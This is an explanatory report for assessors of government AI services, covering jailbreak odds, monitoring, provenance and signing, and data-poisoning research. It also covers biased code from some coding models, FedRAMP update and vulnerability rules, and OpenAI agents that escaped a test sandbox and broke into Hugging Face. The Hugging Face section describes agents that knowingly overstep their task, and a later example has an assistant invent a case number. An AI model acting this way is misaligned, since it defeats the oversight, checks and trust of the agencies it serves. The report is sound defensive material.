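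| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest) | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical weapons) | 13% | 76% |
| 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon, chemical weapons) | 44% | 99.7% |

Real jailbreak attempts aren't independent, and attackers differ in skill. Gray Swan's public red-teaming figures include 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people. About 2.8% succeeded, but only 1,179 people had any success, with an average of 133 successes each. The formula therefore overestimates the risk from an unskilled attacker and underestimates the risk from a skilled one.

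Because persistence helps so much, an assessor should examine whatever limits it, including rate limits, account bans and monitoring. Suppose the provider notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and closes the account as soon as it notices one. An attacker who keeps trying then succeeds before losing the account with probability

*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (*p*), monitoring that catches one failed attempt in ten limits the attacker's overall chance of success to about 9%. If it catches half of them, the chance falls to about 2%. With no monitoring and no limit on attempts, the attacker will eventually succeed. A provider may therefore gain more from monitoring failed attempts than from slightly improving its refusal rate.

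Banning a user works only if they can't open another account. Ten accounts would give an attacker ten chances at 9%, or about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. A government service has an advantage because employees sign in through their agency and normally have one account each.

If the document assistant's provider sends every request through one account at the model company, the model company can't tell whether refused requests come from one persistent employee or many ordinary ones. It might miss repeated jailbreak attempts, or it might close the account and cut off every agency. The provider should attach a pseudonym for each user to the requests and watch for repeated refusals itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes blocking and monitoring among the company's safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) suggests that monitoring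 users may also suit companies that build on other developers' models.

The assessor can send a series of forbidden requests from one account and record when the service slows down, blocks the account or alerts someone. They should also check that a person responds to the alert.

### Filters that block legitimate work

The easiest way to pass a jailbreak test is to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, but this would make the assistant useless to many government employees. A security analyst has to discuss malware, a public health officer has to discuss pathogens, and an investigator may need a summary of a violent threat. If the assistant refuses to help an analyst during an intrusion, the agency loses a service when it needs it, which resembles a traditional availability problem more than most jailbreaks do.

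Attacks are rare, so even an accurate filter will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose employees send 10,000 requests a day, of which five are malicious. A filter that blocks 99% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones will stop about five attacks and 200 legitimate requests.

Anthropic openly makes this trade. It sets the classifiers for Fable 5 to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and this margin is wider than for earlier models. It expects to block penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do every day, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. It counts log analysis, incident response, patch management and reverse engineering malware as benign, so any blocks there are likely to be mistakes. Fable 5.1 has fewer such mistakes than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards still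 trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

An agency may be able to avoid some of these blocks. Anthropic lets organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but without the same safeguards in those fields. An agency could give Mythos to its security team and Fable to everyone else. The assessor would then need separate jailbreak results for each model, and evidence that ordinary employees can't reach Mythos.

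Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces an index that measures refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The index combines four public tests with one that uses common adversarial techniques. It is a reasonable way to compare models, but the harmless questions in a general test may be very different from those in an agency's work.

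For the document assistant, the agency could collect 300 real tasks from its analysts, investigators and other staff, with confidential details removed. The tester should run them with the same model and filter settings as the jailbreak test. Otherwise, the provider could tighten the filter for one test and loosen it for the other. The tester should count outright refusals, answers that leave out the part the employee needed, and requests that the service passes to a weaker model, as Fable 5.1's filters sometimes do.

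The results need breaking down by type of work. If the assistant blocks 24 of the 300 tasks, the overall block rate is 8%, which many agencies would accept. But if 20 of the blocked tasks are among 60 incident response tasks, analysts dealing with an intrusion would lose the assistant's help on a third of their requests.

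## Checking where a model came from

An assessor who tests a model for prompt injection, leaks and jailbreaks sees only how it responds to the prompts in the test. If the model has a backdoor and no tester tries the phrase that triggers it, the model will pass. The assessor therefore also needs evidence of the model's history, which should answer four questions:

1. Who trained the model, and whose earlier model, if any, did they start from?
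2. What data did they train it on?
3. What code did they use to train it, and what code runs when the service loads it?
4. Is the file now in use the one that the provider approved?

### What existing controls establish

Cloud certification includes supply chain controls, such as the two FedRAMP indicators described earlier, but these controls work less well for a model than for ordinary software.

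| Control | What it covers for ordinary software | What it can establish about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier review | The supplier's identity, certificates and contract terms | Who supplied the model, but not always whose model the supplier started from |
| Software inventory | Every library in the product, with its version | Which programs run the model, and which weights if the provider lists them |
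| Integrity check | Whether anyone has altered a file | Whether the file in use is the approved one |
| Monitoring for upstream flaws | Published flaws in the listed versions | Flaws in the programs around the model, but rarely in the weights |

None of these controls covers the training data. A provider could meet all four while using a model whose developer had unknowingly trained it on an attacker's documents.

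### Hashes and signatures

A hash, or checksum, is a short string that a program computes from a file. If even one of the billions of numbers in a model changes, the hash changes too. The provider records the hash when it approves the model and computes it again whenever the service loads the file.

The recorded hash must come from a trustworthy source. If the provider copied it from the page where it downloaded the model, an intruder who controlled that page could have replaced both the model and the hash. Such an intrusion is plausible, since OpenAI models under test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026.

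A digital signature links the hash to a publisher. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, released a tool that signs models of any size and format. They work at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, and built it within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that puts it into service, so the file often passes between companies. Signing works like this:

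1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list, either with a private key or through Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an account such as a work email address.
3. The provider downloads the model and its signature, and enters the identity of the publisher it expects.
4. The provider's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the signed list and checks who signed it.

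The provider has to check a signature against the real publisher's identity, because anyone can sign a model. In the PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023, researchers edited an open model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a name one letter short of the real publisher's. They could have validly signed it under that name. For this reason, the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* includes both the signer's claimed identity and the login service that confirms it. According to Google (2023), if models are signed, a tampered model would either fail verification or be traceable to its signer.

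An assessor can test all this quickly by trying to start the service with a spare copy of the model that has one byte changed, and then with an intact model signed by a different publisher. Both attempts should fail. The assessor should also ask whether the provider compresses the model to make it cheaper to run. Compression changes the files, so the publisher's signature no longer matches, and the provider has to verify the original, record the conversion and sign the result itself. If the provider hasn't planned for this, an engineer may have switched the signature check off.

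Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a verified model as "exactly what was intended by its creators". That is true of the file but not necessarily of the model's behaviour. A valid signature, like a matching checksum, doesn't rule out a backdoor. The creators may have trained the model on poisoned data without noticing, or added the backdoor themselves.

### Files that can run code

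Some file formats, including pickle, a common way of saving data in Python, can run hidden code when somebody loads a model. An attacker who hides code among the weights can take over the server that loads them, even if nobody ever prompts the model.

Scanners look for such programs but can miss them. *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), an opinion piece by Mario Vuksan of the security company ReversingLabs, describes malicious models that the company found on Hugging Face in early 2025. The attackers had packed them in a type of archive that the site's scanner couldn't open. The hidden program was an ordinary "reverse shell", which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on it.

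Refusing pickle files altogether is safer. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so the file contains no code to run. An assessor can check whether the service accepts pickle files by submitting a harmless one. The assessor should also look for Python files delivered with the weights, because some loading programs will run them if a setting allows it.

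Vuksan complains that AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents, treats scanning model files as supplemental rather than required. His company, ReversingLabs, sells such scanning, but the complaint is fair for any service that downloads models. It matters much less for a provider that only calls another company's model and never loads a file.

### Inventories and build records

An AI bill of materials extends the usual inventory of software components to include datasets, models and the earlier models they derive from. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats for these inventories, now have fields for all three. The inventory is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers discover that a public dataset contains poisoned documents, a provider with a complete inventory can find out the same day which of its models used that dataset. But the provider can list only what its suppliers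 disclose.

A build record describes how a file was made. Google proposes using SLSA, a software security specification, to create these records for models. The record for a training run might give the version of the training code, the hashes of the datasets and the starting model. Ideally, the system that ran the training creates and signs the record, so that an employee can't falsify it later.

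Checking where a model came from was still largely an ambition in 2025. Google (2025) described model signing as a foundation and hoped to extend it to datasets, then to tamper-proof records that both people and software could read. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, set out a similar aim in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

Even a complete build record is harder to verify for a model than for ordinary software. Customers can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the file they received. Repeating the training of a large model could cost millions of dollars, and would probably produce different weights anyway because of tiny differences in how the machines do arithmetic, so customers have to trust whoever ran the training system. The record also identifies the training data but doesn't show that it is clean.

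NIST's SP 800-218A is voluntary guidance for model developers that adapts NIST's general advice on secure software development to generative AI. It identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security and recommends ways to protect them. It also recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning before using it. In January 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposed mapping these practices to the SP 800-53 controls that assessors already use. Until that mapping exists, an assessor can ask a model company whether it follows SP 800-218A, but has to work out which control the answer supports.

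### A record for the document assistant

The document assistant calls a closed model, meaning one whose weights its developer keeps private. Suppose the provider also runs a small open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its rented servers. This second model converts the agency's files into numbers so that the application can search them by meaning. The provider has fine-tuned it on 4,000 old complaint letters. A provenance record for the two models might look like this:

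| Question | Answering model (closed) | Search model (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained it? | The model company, which states in the contract that it used no other developer's model | A named developer, confirmed by signature; the provider did the fine-tuning |
| On what data? | General description in the system card; datasets not disclosed | Original datasets not disclosed; hash and source of the 4,000 letters on file |
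| With what code? | Not disclosed; the company states that it follows SP 800-218A | Original training code not disclosed; version of the fine-tuning code on file; weights stored as safetensors |
| Is it the approved file? | The provider can check only the model's name, version and web address | Hash checked at every start; last test with an altered file on 3 November |
| What remains unknown? | Whether the weights match the version name; what the training data contained | What the original training data contained |

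The last row may be the most useful to an agency, because it shows which claims the provider has accepted without verifying them. An assessor should be suspicious of a record in which this row is empty.

With a closed model, the provider sees a name and a version number, which don't prove which model is running, and it has no file to hash. It can ask for an auditor's report on how the model company controls and checks its own weights, and for a written statement of whose model the company started from. The case of Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, shows why that statement matters. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A customer who had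 reviewed Anysphere as a supplier could have recorded an American company and product and missed where the weights came from.

A provider can do much more to check an open-weight model. It can hash the file, keep an unchanged copy, and test the model as often as it likes on a machine with no internet connection. But it can't tell from the weights what data the model was trained on, and developers who release weights usually don't release the training data.

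### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training text to poison it. This assumption had given developers some reason to think that the size of their datasets protected them, since poisoning a large model would then take an enormous number of documents. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

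The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every model size. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the data, an attacker who succeeded with 250 documents in the smallest dataset would have needed nearly 11,000 in the largest. One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, or generate them in an afternoon.

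Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, and the study doesn't show whether so few documents could make a model write subtly insecure code or leak files. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading models. An attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's filtering, if there is any, and into the training data. The effect would then have to last through later training, which backdoors can survive but may not always.

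Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. This makes the risk much more relevant to the document assistant, because its provider fine-tuned the search model on letters from the public, so anyone who wrote to the agency could have contributed to the training data. A contractor might have sent dozens of letters that used an odd phrase, hoping the model would learn to rank documents containing it above all others. The provider can reduce this risk by limiting how many letters it takes from one sender and having someone look through them for repeated passages, and an assessor can check both measures.

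Finding a backdoor after training is much harder. If the trigger is an unknown pair of words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 100 million possible pairs, and a tester who tried one every second would need just over three years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but difficult if it produces a slightly weaker password check.

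Testers do better when they can guess what the trigger might be. They can then give the model the same task many times, change a single phrase and compare the results. Several companies have used this method on Chinese coding models.

### Code that gets worse for certain customers

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled of these tests. Luria's company, Hirundo, repeatedly asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to build the same small web application, changing only the customer's name in the instructions. Users could sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo then ran ready-made attacks against every application that worked. Luria also summarises earlier tests by the security company CrowdStrike and the consulting firm Booz Allen. The percentages for Hirundo's first comparison come from *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren,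 2026).

| Tester | Model | What changed in the request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | A mention of Tibet | Vulnerable code 27.2% of the time, compared with 19% without it |
| Booz Allen | Four Chinese coding models | The customer was the US government | Three wrote more vulnerable code; Qwen3-Coder's increase was the largest, at 130% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder | A US defence contractor instead of a Chinese one | 70% of applications could be hacked, compared with 59% |
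| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder, told to write secure code | A US defence contractor instead of a neutral customer | Applications 27% more likely to be hackable |

Hirundo built 190 applications for each of the two contractors. If the customer's name made no difference, a gap as large as 11 percentage points would appear by chance about once in 40 experiments. That would be reasonable evidence if this were the only comparison, but Hirundo highlighted three, which makes a chance result more likely. The earlier tests found differences in the same direction, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

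Hirundo ran the model on its own machines, which rules out interference by Alibaba's servers. It also changed the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. Hirundo sells this treatment, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Luria describes the findings above as early evidence of backdoors, but none of the tests shows that anyone planted one. A developer could have deliberately trained the model to write worse code for Beijing's opponents. But a model trained to avoid or disparage certain groups might also write worse code for them without anyone having planned it. Luria leaves the cause open and argues that the customer gets a weaker application either way. That is correct, but an accusation of sabotage needs evidence of intent.

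These results aren't evidence of a tampered file either. If Alibaba signed Qwen3-Coder, the version with the biased code would pass verification, while Hirundo's repaired version would fail unless Hirundo signed it under its own name.

Uren points out that more than half of the applications failed even for the favoured customer, so anyone using this model's code needs other checks. A company that tested every application before release would catch many of the flaws, whatever caused them.

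### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are harder to trace than this equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

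The committees found such models in everyday use. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and running costs.

The chairs' evidence supports several concerns, and only some of it is about how the models behave. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the section on security risks cites the research on insecure code and an assessment that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Testers cut that model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This is a serious finding about misuse, but it isn't evidence that Zhipu tampered with anything, since anyone can retrain downloaded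 weights, whichever country they come from. It does give a provider a good reason to check the signature on an open-weight model from a reseller, because somebody may have removed the model's safeguards after its release.

Another concern is how the developers obtained their training data. In a joint advisory in September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. The allegations are about copying a model's abilities, which is different from hiding a backdoor in the copy.

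None of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment from Smalley (2026) for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, but they had already given the committees their side. Airbnb and DoorDash said that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. That weakens the comparison with Huawei, whose equipment workers had to remove from cell towers.

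But hosting a model at home doesn't change how it behaves. Luria notes that a weakness in generated code remains wherever the code is used. The chairs also argue that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A backdoor's trigger is hard to find if it is unknown, which supports their argument. If tests can't rule out a backdoor, a customer has to partly trust the developer, and it is reasonable to trust a developer less if a rival government could pressure it.

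But the same uncertainty applies to every other model. An attacker can put poisoned pages on the public web, where developers in any country may collect them. Outside testers can also inspect less of a closed American model than of an open Chinese one. A rule based only on nationality would also exclude models that companies choose because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also recommend a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials. The case for these two measures is stronger than the case for a ban, because they would help even customers who see no danger in Chinese models. A ban would also be hard to enforce without them, since an agency can't exclude a base model that its supplier hasn't disclosed. The Trump administration was considering requiring companies to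 publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

The agency or Congress, not the assessor, should decide whether a developer's country makes it untrustworthy. The assessor can check that the provenance record names the base model and its developer, and can run a version of Hirundo's test on the service itself. For the document assistant, the tester might ask it to summarize the same 50 complaints several hundred times, with the agency's real name in the system instructions for half the requests and an invented name for the other half. If the summaries for the real agency leave out serious complaints more often, the provider has a problem to fix, whatever country the model came from.

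## Model updates, vulnerabilities and incidents after certification

The company that supplies the document assistant's model may release a new one a few weeks after the assessor finishes. The provider then has to decide whether to switch, whom to tell and whether to repeat any tests. FedRAMP leaves most of these decisions to the provider, subject to rules on giving notice.

### Which changes need notice

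FedRAMP uses NIST's definition of a significant change, which is one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) divides these changes into four types, and a provider in Classes B to D checks them in this order:

1. A class change moves the whole service to another certification class and requires a new assessment.
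2. A routine recurring change is ordinary upkeep, such as patching or adding capacity. It needs no notice.
3. A transformative change introduces substantial risks that somebody has to assess in depth. The provider must give notice before and after.
4. Any other significant change is adaptive, and the provider gives notice only afterwards.

In FedRAMP's two AI examples, adding models to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it doesn't expose federal customer data to new services. Adding an AI capability is transformative if it affects that data differently from existing capabilities, for instance by training on it or sending it to another company. Moving the document assistant to the next model from the same company is therefore adaptive, while moving it to another company's model is probably transformative.

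The provider chooses the type of change and must keep a record of its reasoning in case FedRAMP asks for it. Each notice includes the reason for the change, its effect on customers, a plan for checking the affected controls and a copy of the impact analysis. In an emergency, the provider may make the change first and send the notices later.

From 1 January 2027, these rules apply to services that are already certified. A 20x service must comply by its first independent assessment after that date, and a Rev5 service by 1 June.

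A provider might not notice an update. If its settings name only a family of models, the model company could point that name to a newer version. The provider can avoid this by requesting an exact version where the model company allows it, and an assessor can check the setting.

### Two timelines for the document assistant

Suppose the provider finishes moving the assistant to a new model on Monday 1 March 2027. It has ten business days to notify the agencies, so the notice is due by Monday 15 March. Employees could use the new model for two weeks before their agency's security staff hear about it.

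Suppose the provider wants to start training a model on the agency's old complaint files on Monday 5 April. This is a transformative change, so the agency hears about it much earlier.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Last day to announce the initial plan and its likely effects on security (30 business days before) |
| 22 March | Last day to send the final plan (10 business days before) |
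| 5 April | Work starts |
| 9 April | Work finishes |
| 16 April | Last day to report that the work has finished (5 business days after) |
| 23 April | The provider finishes checking the result |
| 30 April | Last day to report the outcome and any new risks (5 business days after) |
| 21 May | Last day to update user guides and similar documents (30 business days after the work finished) |

FedRAMP also recommends that an outside assessor review the plan before the work starts if any security decisions need human judgement.

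The early warning makes sense for training, which is hard to undo. But replacing the answering model could change the assistant's behaviour far more than training a small search model would.

### Why a new model puts earlier results in doubt

A new model has new weights, so test results that depended on the old weights may no longer hold, even if the provider changed nothing else.

| Earlier test | What stays the same | What the new model may change |
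|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Tool permissions and approved addresses | How often it follows instructions in a letter |
| Data leaks | File permissions and the link filter | Whether it writes links in a form that the filter overlooks |
| Jailbreaks | Rate limits and account bans | Which requests it refuses, including legitimate ones |
| Provenance | The check on the model's name and web address | The training data and any backdoor that came with it |

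A more capable model may also use its tools better, which helps the employee but also an attacker who has taken control of the model.

FedRAMP's example of an adaptive change depends on where the data goes, not on how the model behaves. However, FedRAMP defines an adaptive change as one without "substantive potential security risks that need to be assessed in depth", and a provider can't know whether a new model meets that definition before testing it. FedRAMP treats its definitions as binding, whereas the examples appear as tips. If the new model followed instructions in hostile letters ten times as often as the old one, an assessor could argue that the change was transformative, but the provider could reply that FedRAMP lists this kind of change as adaptive.

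### Prior approval and regression tests

Requiring approval for every new model would cause other problems. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes how providers with a government customer used to need the government's permission to improve their services. This gave them a strong incentive to build separate government versions so that their other customers didn't have to wait. FedRAMP made the notification process widely available in February 2026, partly so that agencies could get new capabilities without undue delay.

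Delaying a language model update can also make a service less secure, because newer models usually resist known attacks better. If releases are ten weeks apart, as with Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, a wait of 30 business days would keep an agency on the older model for six of every ten weeks.

Regression tests could meet both concerns. These are tests that developers repeat after a change to make sure that what worked before still works. The provider would run them on the old and new models before switching, while the old model kept serving employees. For the document assistant, they could include:

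- checks that should never fail, such as whether the email tool rejects unlisted addresses and whether Ben is still unable to find Ana's file
- the hostile letters from the certification test, with the same number of attempts on each model
- a fresh search for attacks on the new model, limited to a day, because letters written for the old model may fail for trivial reasons
- the agency's 300 ordinary tasks, to see whether the new model refuses more of them

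The number of attempts affects whether a test can detect a change in risk. If the tester makes 100 attempts on each model, a rise from two successful attacks to five could easily be chance. With 1,000 independent attempts on each, a rise from 20 to 50 would almost certainly be real. A provider that ran only the smaller test could truthfully report no significant difference even if the risk had more than doubled.

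The provider and the agencies should agree in advance on how much worse a new model's results can be. If the new model stays within that limit, the provider switches immediately and attaches the results to its notice. If it doesn't, the provider either keeps the old model or reduces the assistant's permissions, and treats the switch as transformative. Agencies wouldn't have to approve ordinary updates, but they would see evidence about each one.

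FedRAMP's rules already allow a provider to compare a new model with the old one. They recommend, but do not require, automatic vulnerability detection on new or significantly changed components, and they require the notice of an adaptive change to summarise any new risks. However, they don't mention model behaviour. The provider also needs the model company to keep the old model running long enough for the comparison, and should settle this in the contract.

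### How GPT-5.6 reached federal agencies

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 and made it available to federal customers a day later under ChatGPT Enterprise's existing certification. This became widely known only in August, when Kelley reported it. The Department of Health and Human Services received the models in late July, and several were available to its whole staff.

Kelley doesn't say which type of change OpenAI declared. An adaptive change would fit, assuming that agencies' data stayed within the services already approved. Under the current rules, which were still optional for certified services at the time, OpenAI would have had until 24 July to give notice of an adaptive change. For a transformative change, it would have had to announce its plans in late May, about a month before it unveiled the models to selected partners.

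OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with a new agent that gathers material from connected apps and files and produces documents and spreadsheets, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Adding that agent to the government product would probably count as a transformative change, because it would use agencies' data in a new way. A provider may therefore have to split one launch, adding the model immediately and the agent at least six weeks later.

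The government had some influence over GPT-5.6 before its release. Axios reports that the administration asked OpenAI to delay it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions. The request and discussions took place outside the certification process, so an agency couldn't learn from the certificate what had changed.

### Deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities

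FedRAMP (2026) will enforce its new vulnerability rules from 7 December 2026. It had planned to start in June 2027, but chose the earlier date after the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on 10 June. CISA (2026) requires federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. Until 7 March 2027, a provider that isn't following FedRAMP's rules can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, with notice to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any provider that still isn't following them.

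Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), the provider decides for each vulnerability whether a likely attacker who knew about it could probably use it to do harm, and whether input from the public internet could trigger it. The provider also rates the potential impact on agencies from N0 (almost none) to N5. The table shows how many days a Class C provider then has to respond.

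| Potential impact | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5: debilitating for more than one agency | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| N4: debilitating for one agency, or disruptive for several | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| N3: disruptive for one agency | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| N2: narrow effects | 48 | 128 | 192 |

FedRAMP recommends that providers evaluate a vulnerability within five days of detecting it. For the most urgent vulnerabilities, it then recommends a deadline of four days after the evaluation for a Class B provider and 12 hours for a Class D provider. Providers can meet these deadlines by reducing the vulnerability to a lower impact rating, without fully eliminating it.

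### A weakness that no patch removes

Reducing the impact is a good option for prompt injection. Suppose a tester finds that hostile letters sometimes make the document assistant email internal files to an outsider. The provider can't patch the model, but it still has to make the three judgements.

The letters arrive through a form on the agency's website, so the weakness is internet-reachable even if the model itself isn't connected to the internet. FedRAMP counts any component that processes hostile input from the internet, and gives SQL injection as the classic example. If the letters came only on paper and a clerk scanned them, the weakness would arguably not be internet-reachable, although the model would respond in the same way.

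Providers can easily underestimate exploitability if they consider only a single attempt. FedRAMP requires them to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't. If each letter has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 100 would probably succeed at least once, as with repeated jailbreak attempts.

The impact depends on what the assistant can reach. If an attack could expose large amounts of data at several agencies, the rating is N4 and the provider has four days to reduce the impact. It could restrict the email tool to agency addresses and remove outside links and images from answers. If the worst an attack could then do was distort a summary, the provider could reasonably lower the rating to N2. It would then have until 48 days after the evaluation to reduce the impact again. FedRAMP also recommends that Class C providers treat a vulnerability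 like the original N4 one as a reportable incident until they have reduced it to N3 or below, even if nobody has exploited it.

FedRAMP's test for whether a vulnerability is internet-reachable is poorly suited to language models. A vulnerability no longer counts as internet-reachable once the provider intercepts or filters the input that triggers it. This can be reasonable for SQL injection, but a prompt injection filter stops only some hostile inputs, and a provider could double its deadline from four days to eight by installing one. An assessor should accept the lower ranking only if the filter withstands attackers who adapt to it. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested did not withstand such attackers.

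If the provider hasn't eliminated the weakness or made its risk negligible within 192 days, it must label the weakness an "accepted vulnerability" and explain why. The weakness may then receive less attention, because FedRAMP recommends that agencies generally review only accepted vulnerabilities rated above N2, and only when the provider adds them or the agency's own use or authorization changes. A new model could greatly increase the attack success rate without changing the agency's use or authorization, so the provider should evaluate an accepted injection weakness again after every change of model.

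### The Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test and had meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The models ran as many separate agents. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. They used previously unknown flaws to get out of the test environment, exchanged information through an unauthorised channel, and entered Hugging Face with exposed login details and further unknown flaws. Nobody directed them to do this. Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task and carried on, while others refused to take part.

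| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the unauthorised channel and the internet, but the leaders who later handle the July incident don't learn how serious this is |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage caused by the agents, and later restarts the tests |
| 10–12 July | Agents find login details for Hugging Face and enter its servers |
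| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connects to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Federal customers gained access to GPT-5.6 on 10 July, so agencies were starting to use one of the models involved during the attack.

The intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

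OpenAI monitors many of its models by scanning their written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it hadn't applied this monitoring to the tests. It has since estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved the monitoring. OpenAI also found that the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Agencies therefore weren't using GPT-5.6 under the conditions that led to the breach, but a provider that changes those instructions could lose some of the protection.

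Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) describes how FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded at a conference on 23 July. He said of companies that say they lack the resources to deal with a known, exploitable flaw within days, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." He also argued that providers must be able to detect and counter attacks faster than human teams can alone. He announced no new enforcement.

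Faster patching alone wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the models exploited flaws that no one had reported, and a deadline for fixing a flaw starts only after somebody finds it. It is still a reasonable demand, but Waterman's point about detection is more relevant here, because OpenAI had seen warning signs in May. He spoke mainly about how providers should defend themselves, and didn't say what FedRAMP expects of a certified provider whose own models attack someone else.

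### Harm without an outside attacker

Former officials and security experts interviewed for *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks.

Suppose the document assistant gains a tool for filling in web forms, and an employee asks it to report the cleaning firm to another agency. The agency's form requires a case number, which the employee hasn't supplied, so the assistant invents one and submits the form. This happens without a hostile letter or a stolen password, and the employee has permission to use the tool.

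Controls designed to keep strangers out wouldn't prevent this. Limits on the assistant itself are more useful, such as a list of websites where it may submit forms and human approval for each submission. Someone also has to be able to stop the assistant. When one of its most severe alerts goes off, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An assessor could test a similar rule by setting off an alert and timing the response.

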